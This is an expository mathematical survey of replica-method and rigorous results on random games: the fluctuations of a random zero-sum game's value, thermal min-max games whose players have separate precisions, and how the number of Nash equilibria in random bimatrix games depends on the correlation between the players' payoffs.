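$$\frac{\pi}{2\sqrt2}\,\frac\lambda n\approx1.11\,\frac\lambda n .$$

Strictly speaking, the replica calculation does not justify this step. It holds γ fixed as the game grows and neglects corrections that are small compared with $1/\sqrt n$. Here γ approaches 1 and the answer is of order $1/n$, so the neglected corrections could have been as large as the answer.

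### Fluctuations from game to game

The leading-order replica calculation also does not give how much the value varies between games. For a square game it gives zero at order $1/\sqrt n$, so it cannot show that a typical value is of order $1/n$. Faris and Maier conjectured this order in *The Value of a Random Game*, based on computer experiments from 1987. The experiments also showed that about half of the probabilities in an optimal strategy are zero. A player who chooses uniformly at random risks a loss larger than a value of this size, and Faris and Maier called the difference the advantage of rationality. In *Confirmation in Experimental Mathematics*, they recount later learning that Kuhn and Quandt had made a similar conjecture about optimal strategies in 1963.

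Proofs of the replica predictions came slowly. Jonasson (2004), in *On the optimal strategy in a random game*, showed that the mean number of strategies in use in square Gaussian games is $(\frac12+o(1))n$, as the replica calculation predicts. For a typical game, he could show only that the number lies between about $0.1n$ and $0.9n$. He also proved an upper bound of order $1/\sqrt n$ for the value of the game and suggested that the true order was close to $1/n$.

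To prove that the fluctuations are of order $1/n$, Cosson and Massoulié compare the game with a simpler random problem by means of an inequality due to Yehoram Gordon. Let $g$ and $h$ be independent vectors of $n$ and $m$ standard Gaussian numbers, and let $x$ and $y$ be the two players' mixed strategies, with probabilities that add up to 1. The simpler problem replaces the expected payoff $x^{\mathsf T}Cy$, which involves $nm$ random entries, by

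$$\|y\|\,g\cdot x+\|x\|\,h\cdot y ,$$

which involves only $n+m$. Gordon's inequality states that the value of the game is at most $t$ with no more than twice the probability that the simpler min-max is at most $t$. The symmetry between the players gives the corresponding bound for values above $t$. So if the simpler problem rarely strays far from some number, the game rarely does either.

The simpler problem is nearly solvable by inspection. The maximiser wants her probability where $h$ is positive, and the minimiser wants hers where $g$ is negative. Suppose they choose $y$ proportional to the positive part $h^+$ and $x$ proportional to $g^-$, the negative part of $g$ with its sign reversed. The expression becomes

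$$\|x\|\,\|y\|\,\big(\|h^+\|-\|g^-\|\big).$$

The two norms in the bracket are close to $\sqrt{m/2}$ and $\sqrt{n/2}$, with fluctuations of order 1. In a nearly square game, $\|x\|\,\|y\|$ is close to $\pi/n$. With $m=n+\lambda\sqrt n$, the bracket has mean $\lambda/(2\sqrt2)$, and multiplying by $\pi/n$ reproduces the replica result, including its constant. The strategies also have the shape that the replica method predicts at γ = 1, that of a Gaussian vector with its negative entries set to zero.

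Cosson and Massoulié bound these factors instead of evaluating them, so their theorem is much less precise than this sketch. For $n\le m\le2n$, they prove that the value lies between

$$\frac14\,\frac{\sqrt m-\sqrt n}{n}-\frac tn\qquad\text{and}\qquad40\sqrt2\,\frac{\sqrt m-\sqrt n}{n}+\frac tn,$$

except with a probability that decreases like $e^{-ct^2}$ in $t$, apart from a term exponentially small in $n$. When $m=n+\lambda\sqrt n$, this means a mean of order $\lambda/n$ and fluctuations of order $1/n$. For 200 strategies against 400, leaving out the terms in $t$, the limits are 0.007 and 1.66. The replica value of 0.047 lies between them, but the theorem could hardly be said to confirm it.

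The comparison also overstates the fluctuations. The bracket has variance 5/4, so the simpler problem has a standard deviation of $\frac{\sqrt5}2\frac\pi n\approx3.5/n$. In its basic form, Gordon's inequality compares the simpler problem with the game plus an extra term $\|x\|\,\|y\|\,z$, where $z$ is another Gaussian number. This term has a standard deviation of about $\pi/n$, and subtracting its variance leaves $\frac{5\pi^2}{4n^2}-\frac{\pi^2}{n^2}=\frac{\pi^2}{4n^2}$, which suggests a standard deviation of $\pi/(2n)$ for the game.

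Cover's formula leads to the same number. When $m=n+\lambda\sqrt n$ and $n$ is large, the formula gives a probability of $\Phi(\lambda/\sqrt2)$ that the value is positive. If the value is approximately Gaussian, its mean must therefore be $\lambda/\sqrt2$ times its standard deviation. The replica calculation gives a mean of $\frac{\pi}{2\sqrt2}\frac\lambda n$, so the standard deviation must be $\frac\pi{2n}\approx1.57/n$. Faris and Maier had estimated $1.6/n$ from their simulations.

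Zhou (2026), in *Equilibrium Fluctuations and Exact Ties in Random Matrix Games*, proved all of this in November, with the main results checked by computer. In a large square game, $n$ times the value is approximately Gaussian with standard deviation π/2. When $m=n+\lambda\sqrt n$, it has the same standard deviation and is centered at $\frac{\pi}{2\sqrt2}\lambda$, so the replica slope is exact even in the range where its derivation was doubtful. Zhou also proved that the self-overlap tends to π and that the probabilities follow the truncated Gaussian law.

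Zhou proved that the number of strategies in use has variance $n/8$, half what it would be if each strategy had an independent chance of 1/2 of being used. The standard deviation is therefore $0.354\sqrt n$, close to the $0.35\sqrt n$ in the simulations of Faris and Maier. The variance is smaller because both players must use the same number of strategies. Each player's unused strategies must do worse than the used ones against the opponent's mixture, and the two sets of conditions give two independent random quantities, each with variance $n/4$. The number of strategies in use exceeds $n/2$ by the average of these quantities, which has variance $n/8$. The value of the game is proportional to their difference, so in the limit it is independent of the number in use. In a 100 by 100 game, each player typically uses between 46 and 54 strategies, and the value is usually within 0.016 of zero.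 A player who chose uniformly at random could lose about 0.25 per round to an opponent who knew this.

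## Zero-sum games between players who err

Ichikawa's model of players with separate precisions, called thermal min-max games, extends the replica calculation to zero-sum play anywhere between random and perfect.

### Two precisions

The minimiser moves first and draws a mixed strategy $x$ at random, with good strategies more likely. The maximiser sees $x$, but not the row that it will eventually produce, and draws a mixed strategy $y$ in reply. The minimiser's probabilities add up to $N$ and the maximiser's to $M$. With $L=\sqrt{NM}$ and independent standard normal numbers $C_{ij}$, the minimiser pays

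$$E(x,y)=\sqrt{\frac\sigma L}\,\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}x_iy_j ,$$

where σ sets the size of the random payoffs. The maximiser draws $y$ with density proportional to $e^{\beta_{\max}E(x,y)}$. The normalising factor of this density defines a soft maximum,

$$Z_y(x)=\int e^{\beta_{\max}E(x,y)}dy,\qquad \phi(x)=\frac1{\beta_{\max}}\log Z_y(x).$$

For large $\beta_{\max}$, $\phi(x)$ approaches the payment against the best reply. At finite precision it equals, up to a constant, the expected payment minus $D/\beta_{\max}$. Here $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the maximiser's distribution of replies departs from uniform, so $D/\beta_{\max}$ acts as a cost of choosing carefully. The minimiser draws $x$ with density proportional to $e^{-\beta_{\min}\phi(x)}$, and the two-temperature free energy is

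$$F=-\frac1{\beta_{\min}}\log\int e^{-\beta_{\min}\phi(x)}dx .$$

Suppose that in the small zero-sum table from the beginning, the column player, who pays, moves first and chooses column 1 with probability $c$, and the row player replies with $\beta_{\max}=1$. At the equilibrium strategy, $c=0.4$, both rows earn the same, so the row player chooses her mixture uniformly at random and plays row 1 half of the time on average. This is more than the optimal 2/5, so the column player benefits from playing column 2 more often. The soft maximum falls from 0.20 at $c=0.4$ to its minimum of 0.14 at $c\approx0.15$. A perfectly precise column player would therefore leave the equilibrium strategy.

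### Copies within copies

Because $\beta_{\min}\phi(x)$ is a multiple of $\log Z_y(x)$, the outer weight is a power of the inner partition function:

$$Z=\int\big[Z_y(x)\big]^k\,dx,\qquad k=-\frac{\beta_{\min}}{\beta_{\max}} .$$

Ichikawa first treats $k$ as a positive integer. Then $Z^n$ contains $n$ copies of the minimiser's strategy, each with its own $k$ copies of the maximiser's reply, all facing the same payoffs. After averaging over the payoffs, Ichikawa continues the formula to negative $k$ and takes $n\to0$ as usual.

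A positive $k$ describes a different game, in which the first mover favours strategies with a large soft maximum and so helps the second mover. The calculation thus starts from players with a common interest and reaches opponents by continuing through $k=0$ to negative $k$. The idea comes from Varga's *Minimax Games, Spin Glasses and the Polynomial-Time Hierarchy of Complexity Classes*, which borrowed negative numbers of replicas from work by Viktor Dotsenko, Silvio Franz and Marc Mézard on magnets with slowly changing interactions.

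In $Z^n$, the payoff $C_{ij}$ multiplies the sum of $x_i^ay_j^{al}$ over all copies $a$ and replies $l$. Averaging over the payoffs squares this sum and leaves the exponent

$$\frac{\sigma\beta_{\max}^2L}2\sum_{a,b}\sum_{l,s}Q^x_{ab}\,Q^y_{al,bs},$$

where $Q^x$ and $Q^y$ contain the overlaps of the minimiser's strategies and of the maximiser's replies. Ichikawa assumes the following pattern.

| Pair of copies | Overlap |
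|---|---|
| A strategy of the minimiser with itself | $Q_x$ |
| Two different draws by the minimiser | $q_x$ |
| A reply with itself | $Q_y$ |
| Two replies to the same draw | $q_1$ |
| Replies to two different draws | $q_0$ |

Different copies of the minimiser have one overlap, as in replica symmetry. Different replies have two, which is the pattern of one-step replica symmetry breaking. The Hubbard-Stratonovich transformation therefore needs two Gaussian fields for the maximiser, $z$ for all replies and η for the replies to one draw. A single column then has weight $e^{hy}$ with

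$$h=\mu+\beta_{\max}\gamma^{1/4}\sqrt\sigma\,\Big(\sqrt{q_x}\,z+\sqrt{Q_x-q_x}\,\eta\Big),$$

where μ keeps the maximiser's total at $M$. As $n\to0$, each column contributes

$$\mathbb E_z\log\mathbb E_\eta\Big[\Big(\int_0^\infty e^{hy}dy\Big)^k\Big].$$

The inner integral is infinite when $h\ge0$. This is not a problem for negative $k$, because infinity raised to a negative power is zero. The minimiser avoids strategies that would give the maximiser such a strong incentive to play one column.

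### Why the replies have two overlaps

The second level comes from η in the formula for $h$, which represents what changes from one of the minimiser's draws to the next. The field $z$ represents what all the draws have in common. Two replies to the same draw share both $z$ and η, so they are more alike than replies to different draws. If the minimiser always drew the same strategy, $Q_x$ would equal $q_x$, η would drop out, and $q_1$ would equal $q_0$.

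This happens when the minimiser becomes perfectly precise, where Ichikawa finds that $q_1-q_0$ shrinks like $1/\beta_{\min}$. The gap is already present when the payoffs are so small that both players choose almost uniformly. To first order in σ,

$$q_1\approx1+2\sqrt\gamma\,\beta_{\max}^2\sigma,\qquad q_0\approx1+\sqrt\gamma\,\beta_{\max}^2\sigma .$$

In the coordination game, by contrast, different overlap values appear only above β = 1 and persist for perfectly rational players, because these values come from many competing conventions.

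The two precisions in a thermal game also fix $k$ in advance, whereas the group size $m$ in Parisi's scheme comes from optimising the free energy. Unlike $1-m$, the quantity $1-k$ cannot be a probability, because it is greater than 1.

Convexity is another reason not to expect several clusters. The payment is linear in $x$, which makes the soft maximum convex in $x$, so the minimiser's distribution is log-concave and cannot have separate peaks. Barbier, Panchenko and Sáenz proved in *Strong replica symmetry for high-dimensional disordered log-concave Gibbs measures* (2020) that overlaps take nearly fixed values for a wide class of random log-concave distributions. Their theorem requires bounds on every coordinate that do not grow with the system. A scaled probability can be as large as $N$, so the theorem supports the assumption here without proving it.

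When the maximiser's problem isn't convex, the order of play and the existence of multiple good outcomes can both matter. Varga studied a version of the coordination game with an adversary. The minimiser first gives every player a bias of strength $g$ towards +1 or −1, and the maximiser then chooses all the actions. The maximiser can always pick the best convention or its mirror image, and the biases lower the potential of at most one of them. The outcome per player is therefore at least 0.763, the best potential without biases. Varga's simplest estimate at $g=0.5$ is 0.49, well below this bound. Allowing two overlaps, as the order of play requires, improves the estimate, but it still falls below the bound for small $g$. Varga left open whether further levels of replica symmetry breaking would fix this.

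### Nearly random play

For small σ, Ichikawa expands the average free energy divided by $L$:

$$\nu=\frac1{\sqrt\gamma\,\beta_{\max}}-\frac{\sqrt\gamma}{\beta_{\min}}+\sigma\Big(\beta_{\max}-\frac{\beta_{\min}}2\Big)+O(\sigma^2).$$

The first two terms are the volumes of the two strategy sets and do not depend on the payoffs. They disappear if one averages over strategies instead of integrating. The linear term weights the maximiser's precision twice as heavily as the minimiser's. Ichikawa attributes this to one choice being nested inside the other, and a short calculation shows where the factor of two comes from.

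For a fixed strategy $x$ and weak payoffs, the soft maximum is the mean payment over uniformly drawn replies plus $\beta_{\max}/2$ times the variance of that payment, which is about $\sigma LQ_x$. A uniformly drawn mixed strategy is uneven and has self-overlap $Q_x = 2$, so the maximiser's precision adds about $\beta_{\max}\sigma L$.

The minimiser's precision subtracts $\beta_{\min}/2$ times the variance of $\phi(x)$ over her own strategies. To leading order, $\phi(x)$ is the payment against the average reply, which spreads its probability evenly and has self-overlap 1. The variance is therefore only $\sigma L$, and she gains $\beta_{\min}\sigma L/2$. She can only prepare for an average reply, whereas the maximiser sees her strategy before replying and can exploit its accidental unevenness.

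The expected payment, again divided by $L$ and to first order, is $\sigma(2\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\min})$. The maximiser's contribution is twice as large as in the free energy because the soft maximum subtracts a penalty for precision. The minimiser therefore needs twice the maximiser's precision to break even.

The ratio γ enters the payoff terms only at order $\sigma^2$. If both players have precision β, Ichikawa's second-order term reduces to

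$$\frac{\sigma^2\beta^3}4\Big(\sqrt\gamma+\frac1{\sqrt\gamma}\Big),$$

which is the same for γ and 1/γ. At this order it makes no difference which of two equally careless players has more strategies, and the maximiser is ahead either way. Between perfectly rational players it is the number of strategies that decides who has the advantage.

### The simulations

Most of Ichikawa's numerical evidence concerns perfect play. The comparison described earlier, with 200 strategies for the maximiser, tests only the limit in which both precisions are infinite.

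A second set of simulations tests finite precision. The maximiser has 80 strategies, γ is 0.8, 1 or 1.2, and $\beta_{\max}$ is 0.1, 0.5 or 1. The ratio $\beta_{\min}/\beta_{\max}$ runs from 0.75 to 1.25 in steps of 0.05, giving 99 combinations. The free energy is hard to estimate because a few strategies with a very small $Z_y(x)$ can dominate the average when $k$ is negative. Ichikawa therefore uses annealed importance sampling, which starts from uniformly drawn strategies and raises the minimiser's precision in 1,000 steps. Each of the ten trials runs 3,000 parallel chains. The estimates follow the replica curves closely at all settings.

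The strength of this evidence depends on $\beta_{\max}$. Ichikawa's definition of the free energy includes the two volume terms. At $\beta_{\max}=0.1$ their sum ranges from about −5.5 to 4.0 over the tested settings, while the payoffs contribute only 0.04 to 0.06 according to the expansion. A curve that includes the volume terms would therefore look right even if the payoff part were quite wrong. The runs at $\beta_{\max}=1$ are more informative because the volume terms are ten times smaller and the payoffs matter more. All 99 comparisons concern the free energy, so the predicted overlaps and expected payments at finite precision have not been tested directly. The simulations also leave out very unequal players, for whom the asymmetry between the two precisions would be most interesting.

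### Two kinds of noisy equilibrium

Ichikawa presents thermal games as a framework that includes quantal response equilibrium. The connection holds only after changes to the model that the replica formulas describe.

In a quantal response equilibrium, players with zero precision play every pure strategy with equal probability. In the thermal game with uniform priors, a minimiser with zero precision draws a mixed strategy at random. Her strategies are even on average, but each one is uneven, and the maximiser sees it before replying. This difference affects the payments. If both players instead make small logit adjustments to even mixtures at the same time, the expected payment per $L$ is $\sigma(\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\min})$ to first order, so the two precisions have equal weight.

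Ichikawa obtains a quantal response equilibrium by replacing the uniform priors with priors that favour high-entropy mixed strategies, then sending both inverse temperatures to infinity. In this limit each player has a single mixed strategy, and the only remaining effect of the noise is a reward for spreading probability over pure strategies. (The minimiser's prior appears to have the wrong sign in the main text, where it would favour low entropy.) The replica results assume uniform priors, so they do not predict the quantal response equilibria of random games. But the entropy of a mixed strategy is a sum over pure strategies, so including it would change only the weight for each individual row or column in the calculation.

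The thermal game can also be compared with models of sequential play. *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1998) defines an agent quantal response equilibrium, in which a separate agent makes a noisy choice at each decision point. Ichikawa states that the thermal game reduces exactly to the logit version of this equilibrium when the players choose among finitely many actions, but there are two discrepancies.

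First, the minimiser in a thermal game responds to the soft maximum, whereas an agent would respond to her expected payoff. In the small table with $\beta_{\max}=1$, a perfectly precise column player who minimises the soft maximum chooses $c\approx0.15$ and pays 0.20 on average. If she minimised the expected payment, she would choose $c\approx0.28$ and pay 0.17. The thermal minimiser counts the maximiser's cost of thinking as her own gain, because the game she is optimising is zero-sum only when that cost is included.

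The other discrepancy is in what the maximiser observes. With finitely many actions, the maximiser sees the chosen column or row, and perfect precision leads to the pure-strategy min-max, which is 1 in the small table. When the maximiser sees only the mixed strategy, it leads to the value of the game, 1/5.

### Continuing to a negative power

Ichikawa makes all the replica results conditional on the two continuations, $n\to0$ and $k$ to a negative number. The results also depend on the assumed overlap pattern. The continuation in $k$ needs particular care because the averages for positive whole numbers are enormous. If $n=k=1$ and both players put all their probability on one pair of pure strategies, then $E=\sqrt\sigma\,L^{3/2}C_{ij}$, and the average of $e^{\beta_{\max}E}$ is $e^{\sigma\beta_{\max}^2L^3/2}$. The volume lost by concentrating on one pair is far too small to offset this, so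 rare matrices with one huge payoff dominate the average. The formula that Ichikawa continues to negative $k$ comes from a different stationary point, where the overlaps stay moderate. That is reasonable for opponents, since the minimiser avoids huge payoffs, but the formula does not give the true growth of the whole-number averages.

The nested calculation has been partly checked. At perfect precision it gives the same equations as Berg and Engel's, which involve no power $k$. Varga solved a min-max game with random biases both with negative replicas and directly, and the answers agreed. In *Statistical Mechanics of Min-Max Problems*, Ichikawa and Hukushima (2024) proved a similar agreement for a game without randomness, in which each side sets many switches to 0 or 1 and the payoff depends only on the fractions set to 1. Because this game needs no disorder average, the result tests the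 continuation in $k$ on its own. But their replica calculation assumes that all inner copies have the same fraction, so the theorem does not test how to choose an overlap pattern in a random game.

Ichikawa and Hukushima use the same nested construction and two-level pattern as the later work on thermal games. They apply these mainly to generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces fake data and a discriminator tries to tell them from real data. In a simple linear model with plentiful data, they find that the generator learns best with half as many fake examples as real ones, and learns nothing once the fake examples outnumber the real ones.

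They also criticise Varga for sending both precisions to infinity at a fixed ratio, and argue that $\beta_{\max}$ must go first in non-convex problems. For the exact free energy this is unnecessary. If the players choose from finite lists $X$ and $Y$, the bounds on an ordinary free energy, applied twice, give

$$\min_x\max_yE-\frac{\log|X|}{\beta_{\min}}\;\le\;F\;\le\;\min_x\max_yE+\frac{\log|Y|}{\beta_{\max}} .$$

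Both errors vanish regardless of how the precisions grow. The nesting already fixes the order of min and max, so the failure of Varga's estimate in the game with an adversary suggests that the problem is in the overlap pattern rather than in the limits.

One way to avoid the continuation from whole numbers is to work with a real power from the start. Albanese, Alessandrelli and colleagues (2026) do this in *Partial annealing and pattern decorrelation in associative neural networks*, for a model of memory in which the stored patterns change slowly while the neurons react quickly. The ratio of the two inverse temperatures appears as a power of the neurons' partition function, as $k$ does in a thermal game, and it may be negative. They get a formula by gradually deforming the model into a solvable one and tracking how the free energy changes. They still assume replica symmetry, so a similar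 derivation for thermal games would also need a separate argument for the overlaps.

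## Counting Nash equilibria when interests partly agree

A large random zero-sum game has a single equilibrium. When the players' interests partly agree, a game can have a great many equilibria with different payoffs, and the problem is to find how many there are and what most of them look like. Berg and Weigt calculated the average number of equilibria in *Entropy and typical properties of Nash equilibria in two-player games* (1999). In 2000, Berg used the replica method to calculate the average of the logarithm of that number, which describes typical games.

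Both players have $N$ strategies. Each pair of strategies has random payoffs, $a_{ij}$ for the row player and $b_{ij}$ for the column player. Both are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $1/N$, and their correlation is κ. We can write $b_{ij}$ as $\kappa a_{ij}$ plus independent noise. At κ = 1/2, a pair of strategies that gives the row player a payoff of two standard deviations gives the column player one standard deviation on average. As before, each player's probabilities are scaled to add up to $N$.

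### One variable for each strategy

At an equilibrium that gives the row player $\nu_x$ and the column player $\nu_y$, each row $i$ is either played with probability $x_i>0$ and earns exactly $\nu_x$, or has $x_i=0$ and earns at most $\nu_x$. Berg and Weigt encode both cases in a single real number $\tilde x_i$. It equals $x_i$ if the row is played, and otherwise the row's payoff minus $\nu_x$, which is at most zero.

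The small table with common payoffs of 2, −1, −1 and 1 has three equilibria. With probabilities that add up to 1, the row player's $\tilde x$ is (1, −3) at the equilibrium with payoff 2, (−2, 1) at the one with payoff 1, and (2/5, 3/5) at the mixed one. The row player uses the rows whose entries are positive.

With $x_i=\max(\tilde x_i,0)$, the conditions for the row player become one equation per row,

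$$I^x_i=\min(\tilde x_i,0)+\nu_x-\sum_ja_{ij}y_j=0,$$

and the column player has matching equations $I^y_j=0$. The number of equilibria with the given payoffs is then

$$\mathcal N(\nu_x,\nu_y)=\int d\tilde x\,d\tilde y\;\delta\Big(\sum_ix_i-N\Big)\delta\Big(\sum_jy_j-N\Big)\prod_i\delta(I^x_i)\prod_j\delta(I^y_j)\;|\det D| ,$$

where $D$ is the matrix of derivatives of the $I$'s with respect to the $\tilde x$'s and $\tilde y$'s. Strictly, this is a density of equilibria per unit of each payoff. Berg describes the integral as support enumeration done analytically. Each pattern of signs picks a pair of supports, and the delta functions solve the linear equations and check the strategies left out.

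### The determinant

The determinant is needed because a delta function doesn't count its zeros equally. The area under $\delta(3x-6)$ is 1/3, so counting the solution $x=2$ once requires multiplying by the slope, 3. With many variables, the determinant takes the place of the slope. Without the absolute value, some equilibria would count as +1 and others as −1, and by an index theorem of Lloyd Shapley's, all but one would cancel in every nondegenerate game. In the small table, the mixed equilibrium has the opposite sign from the two pure ones.

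Strategies that nobody uses drop out of the determinant, which leaves $|\det a'|\,|\det b'|$. Here $a'$ and $b'$ are the blocks of the payoff tables that belong to the strategies in use. Both players use the same number, $pN$, so the blocks are square. To estimate such a determinant, build the block up one column at a time. Its absolute value is the product of the heights by which each new column sticks out of the space spanned by the earlier ones. When $j$ dimensions are left, the squared height is about $j/N$. Therefore

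$$\log|\det a'|\approx\frac12\sum_{j=1}^{pN}\log\frac jN\approx\frac N2\int_0^p\log t\,dt=\frac{Np}2(\log p-1),$$

and the two blocks together give $Np(\log p-1)$. Berg gets this from the eigenvalues of random matrices. (The integral in Berg's appendix lacks a logarithm, but the result is right.)

Both calculations average the determinant separately from the other factors. This assumes that $\frac1N\log|\det D|$ is nearly the same for all blocks of a given size, and that the blocks found at equilibria are typical. With 32 per cent of the strategies in use, the determinant is about $e^{-0.68N}$, and its exponent is larger in magnitude than that of the number of equilibria. If determinants at equilibria were larger than typical ones by a factor $e^{cN}$, the calculated growth rate would be wrong by $c$. If $c$ also depended on $p$, the formula would give the wrong typical support and payoff.

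Such trouble seems unlikely, because an equilibrium fixes only one combination of the entries in each row of $a'$, namely $\sum_ja_{ij}y_j$, and leaves the other $pN-1$ directions free. It should therefore change about one of the $pN$ heights in the product, which is too few to affect the exponential growth. Berg and Weigt also report checking the assumption by including the determinant in the average.

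### How the copies are coupled

Berg averages $\log\mathcal N$ so that rare games with unusually many equilibria don't dominate the result. The calculation uses $n$ copies, each of which is now an equilibrium of the same game.

The Fourier form of the delta functions brings in a conjugate variable $\hat x_i$ for each row and $\hat y_j$ for each column, and the payoffs then appear linearly in the exponent. In the $n$ copies together, $a_{ij}$ multiplies $iU_{ij}$ and $b_{ij}$ multiplies $iV_{ij}$, with

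$$U_{ij}=\sum_a\hat x^a_iy^a_j,\qquad V_{ij}=\sum_ax^a_i\hat y^a_j .$$

Averaging over the payoffs gives

$$\exp\Big\{-\frac1{2N}\sum_{i,j}\big(U_{ij}^2+2\kappa U_{ij}V_{ij}+V_{ij}^2\big)\Big\}.$$

The squares produce the usual overlaps $q_{ab}$ between the mixed strategies in two copies. The middle term produces a new quantity, $R_{ab}=\frac1N\sum_ii\hat x_i^ax_i^b$, which drops out at κ = 0. To separate the copies, Berg uses two Gaussian fields for each strategy, correlated with each other much like the two payoff tables they replace.

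$R$ describes feedback from the column player, whose mixture has adapted to the row player's. After the separation, a row that the row player uses with weight $x$ earns a Gaussian amount plus $\kappa Rx$, and $R$ is positive in the mean count. When interests conflict, the column player defends against the rows her opponent uses most, so they earn less than they otherwise would. When interests agree, she favours columns that go well with those rows, so they earn more.

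Under replica symmetry, $q_1$ is the overlap of an equilibrium strategy with itself, and $q_0$ is its overlap with the same player's strategy at another equilibrium. The number of equilibria is largest when both players receive the same payoff ν, so the result is a curve $S(\nu)=\frac1N\log\mathcal N(\nu,\nu)$, which has a single pronounced peak. Equilibria away from the peak are exponentially rarer than those at it, so an equilibrium picked at random almost certainly has the payoff, support and overlaps found at the peak.

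### Unrelated payoffs

At κ = 0 the mean number of equilibria can be found without delta functions. In *The Expected Number of Nash Equilibria of a Normal Form Game*, McLennan (2005) writes the mean number of equilibria with given supports as a product of two factors. The first is the expected number of equilibria that use every strategy in the game restricted to those supports. The second is the probability that such an equilibrium remains an equilibrium when the players can also use their other strategies.

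In an equilibrium that uses $k$ rows and $k$ columns, the column player's probabilities $y$ must make all $k$ rows earn the same payoff, which determines $y$ up to a common factor. Reversing the signs of one column of the row player's payoffs leaves their distribution unchanged but reverses the sign of one entry of $y$, so all $2^k$ sign patterns are equally likely. Only the all-plus and all-minus patterns give a valid mixture, so one exists with probability $2^{1-k}$. The same holds for the row player, and if the two players' payoffs are independent, the two probabilities multiply. Each unused row must also earn less than the equilibrium payoff. Its payoff is Gaussian with standard deviation $\|y\|$ (in units where payoffs have variance 1), so this happens with probability $\Phi(\Lambda)$, where $\Lambda$ is the equilibrium payoff divided by $\|y\|$.

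McLennan and Berg (2005), in *Asymptotic expected number of Nash equilibria of two-player normal form games*, worked this out for two players. The mean number of equilibria in which each player uses $k$ strategies is

$$\binom Nk^2\frac{k}{2^{2k-1}\pi}\Big[\int_{-\infty}^\infty\Phi(\Lambda)^{N-k}e^{-k\Lambda^2/2}\,d\Lambda\Big]^2 .$$

Roberts, in *Nash equilibria of Cauchy-random zero-sum and coordination matrix games*, restates the formula, once with a constant twice as large. The case $k=1$ settles which is right, because the mean number of pure equilibria is 1. Roberts also sharpened the asymptotics. The total for all $k$ is about

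$$\frac{2.47}{\sqrt{2N}}\,(1.1512)^{2N},$$

which grows like $e^{0.282N}$, and most of it comes from equilibria in which each player uses 31.6 per cent of the strategies. For $N=100$ the mean number is $2.98\times10^{11}$.

The direction of the vector $y$ is uniformly distributed among directions with positive entries, so the nonzero probabilities follow the positive half of a Gaussian centred at zero. This gives a self-overlap of $\pi/(2p)\approx4.97$. The sum is largest at $\Lambda=\sqrt{2/\pi}$, where the scaled payoff is $1/\sqrt p\approx1.78$. In a game with 100 strategies, each player therefore earns about 0.18 times the standard deviation of a single payoff.

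Berg and Weigt's formula gives the same growth rate and the same support at κ = 0 if one restores a term $E$ that is missing from their printed version but present in Berg's. This agreement is good evidence for the counting integral and for averaging the determinant separately. It does not test the replica step, which the mean count does not use.

### From opposed to identical interests

Solving Berg and Weigt's equations for other correlations gives the following values for the equilibria that dominate the mean count.

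| κ | Growth rate of the number | Scaled payoff ν | Strategies in use | Self-overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 3.14 |
| −0.5 | 0.190 | 1.15 | 36% | 4.50 |
| 0 | 0.282 | 1.78 | 32% | 4.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.331 | 2.09 | 30% | 5.07 |
| 1 | 0.362 | 2.28 | 30% | 5.09 |

According to Berg and Weigt, the replica values for typical games differ from these by at most 3 per cent in the growth rate and 10 per cent in the other columns. At κ = 1, Berg finds a typical growth rate of 0.358. For any κ above −1, the number of equilibria grows exponentially with the size of the game, so even opponents whose interests overlap slightly have many equilibria if the game is large enough.

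An observation by Roberts helps explain the trend. If two players with payoff tables $A$ and $B$ have an equilibrium that uses every strategy, then the same strategies are an equilibrium for $A$ and $-B$, because a player who is indifferent stays indifferent when her payoffs change sign. Blocks of the payoff tables therefore contain equally many candidate equilibria at κ and at −κ. A candidate is an equilibrium of the full game only if neither player would do better with a strategy outside the block. Under conflict, a candidate that gives one player a high payoff usually gives the other a low one, and that second player has many unused strategies that would do better. When interests agree, both payoffs tend to be high together, leaving neither player a better unused strategy.

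In the mean count the correlation acts in just this way. The weight $e^{-k\Lambda^2/2}$, which measures how unlikely a high payoff is for each player, becomes

$$\exp\Big\{-\frac{k\Lambda^2}2\Big(1-\frac{\kappa}{1+\kappa}\,\rho\Big)\Big\},\qquad\rho=\frac1{pq_1},$$

where ρ would be 1 if a player used all her chosen strategies equally often. At κ = 1, ρ is about 0.66, so high payoffs cost a third less in the exponent than they do at κ = 0. The players can then afford to be choosier. They concentrate on fewer strategies, those that pay both of them well, and this raises the self-overlap.

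The equilibria also move apart as κ rises. If a player's mixed strategies at two equilibria were unrelated, their overlap $q_0$ would be 1, because the scaled probabilities average 1. At κ = −1 there is only one equilibrium and $q_0=q_1=\pi$. As κ rises, the ratio $q_0/q_1$ falls throughout, but $q_0$ first increases a little before falling, because the self-overlap $q_1$ grows quickly as the players use fewer strategies. By κ = 1 Berg finds $q_0\approx1.21$, so a player's mixed strategies at two equilibria point about 76 degrees apart. A player with 50 strategies then uses about 15 at each equilibrium, and two independent choices of 15 would have four or five in common. The actual number is somewhat higher, and Berg finds that it exceeds the chance level at every κ, so some strategies are still used at more of a game's equilibria than others.

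For $N=50$ and κ = 1, the typical growth rate gives $e^{0.358\times50}$, or about $6\times10^7$ equilibria. This estimate omits factors that grow more slowly than exponentially, which are not negligible. At κ = 0 and $N=50$, the exponential alone gives 1.3 million, while the full asymptotic formula for the mean gives about 320,000.

Either way, random games have far fewer equilibria than the maximum possible. Ickstadt, Theobald and von Stengel (2026) explain in *Equilibrium Numbers in Non-Square Bimatrix Games* that each equilibrium of a nondegenerate game corresponds to a different corner of a certain polytope, which has at most about $2.6^N$ corners. This is the bound of $e^{0.955N}$ that Berg quotes, about $5\times10^{20}$ for $N=50$. Von Stengel has constructed games with about $2.414^N$ equilibria, but Ickstadt and colleagues note that these games are unlikely to arise in practice because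 their payoffs need such high precision. A much simpler game, in which both players receive 1 if they pick the same strategy and 0 otherwise, also has more equilibria than random games, with $2^N-1$, or about $10^{15}$ for $N=50$.

### Rare equilibria with high payoffs

The curve $S(\nu)$ falls to the right of its peak, and the payoff at which it reaches zero is the highest that both players can get at an equilibrium of a typical game. This limit is 0 for zero-sum games and rises with κ. Berg finds that it goes to infinity at κ ≈ −0.58 (the mean count gives −0.59). Above this threshold the curve approaches zero without crossing it, so for any scaled payoff there are exponentially many equilibria with a higher one, though they are a vanishing share of the total.

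Berg's explanation is that the players can put most of their probability on a few pairs of strategies that happen to give both of them high payoffs. Perhaps surprisingly, this already works at κ = −0.5, where interests are mostly opposed. These equilibria are mixed, since Berg and Weigt find that the mean number of pure equilibria scales as $N^{2\kappa/(1+\kappa)}$, which goes to zero as $N$ grows when κ is negative.

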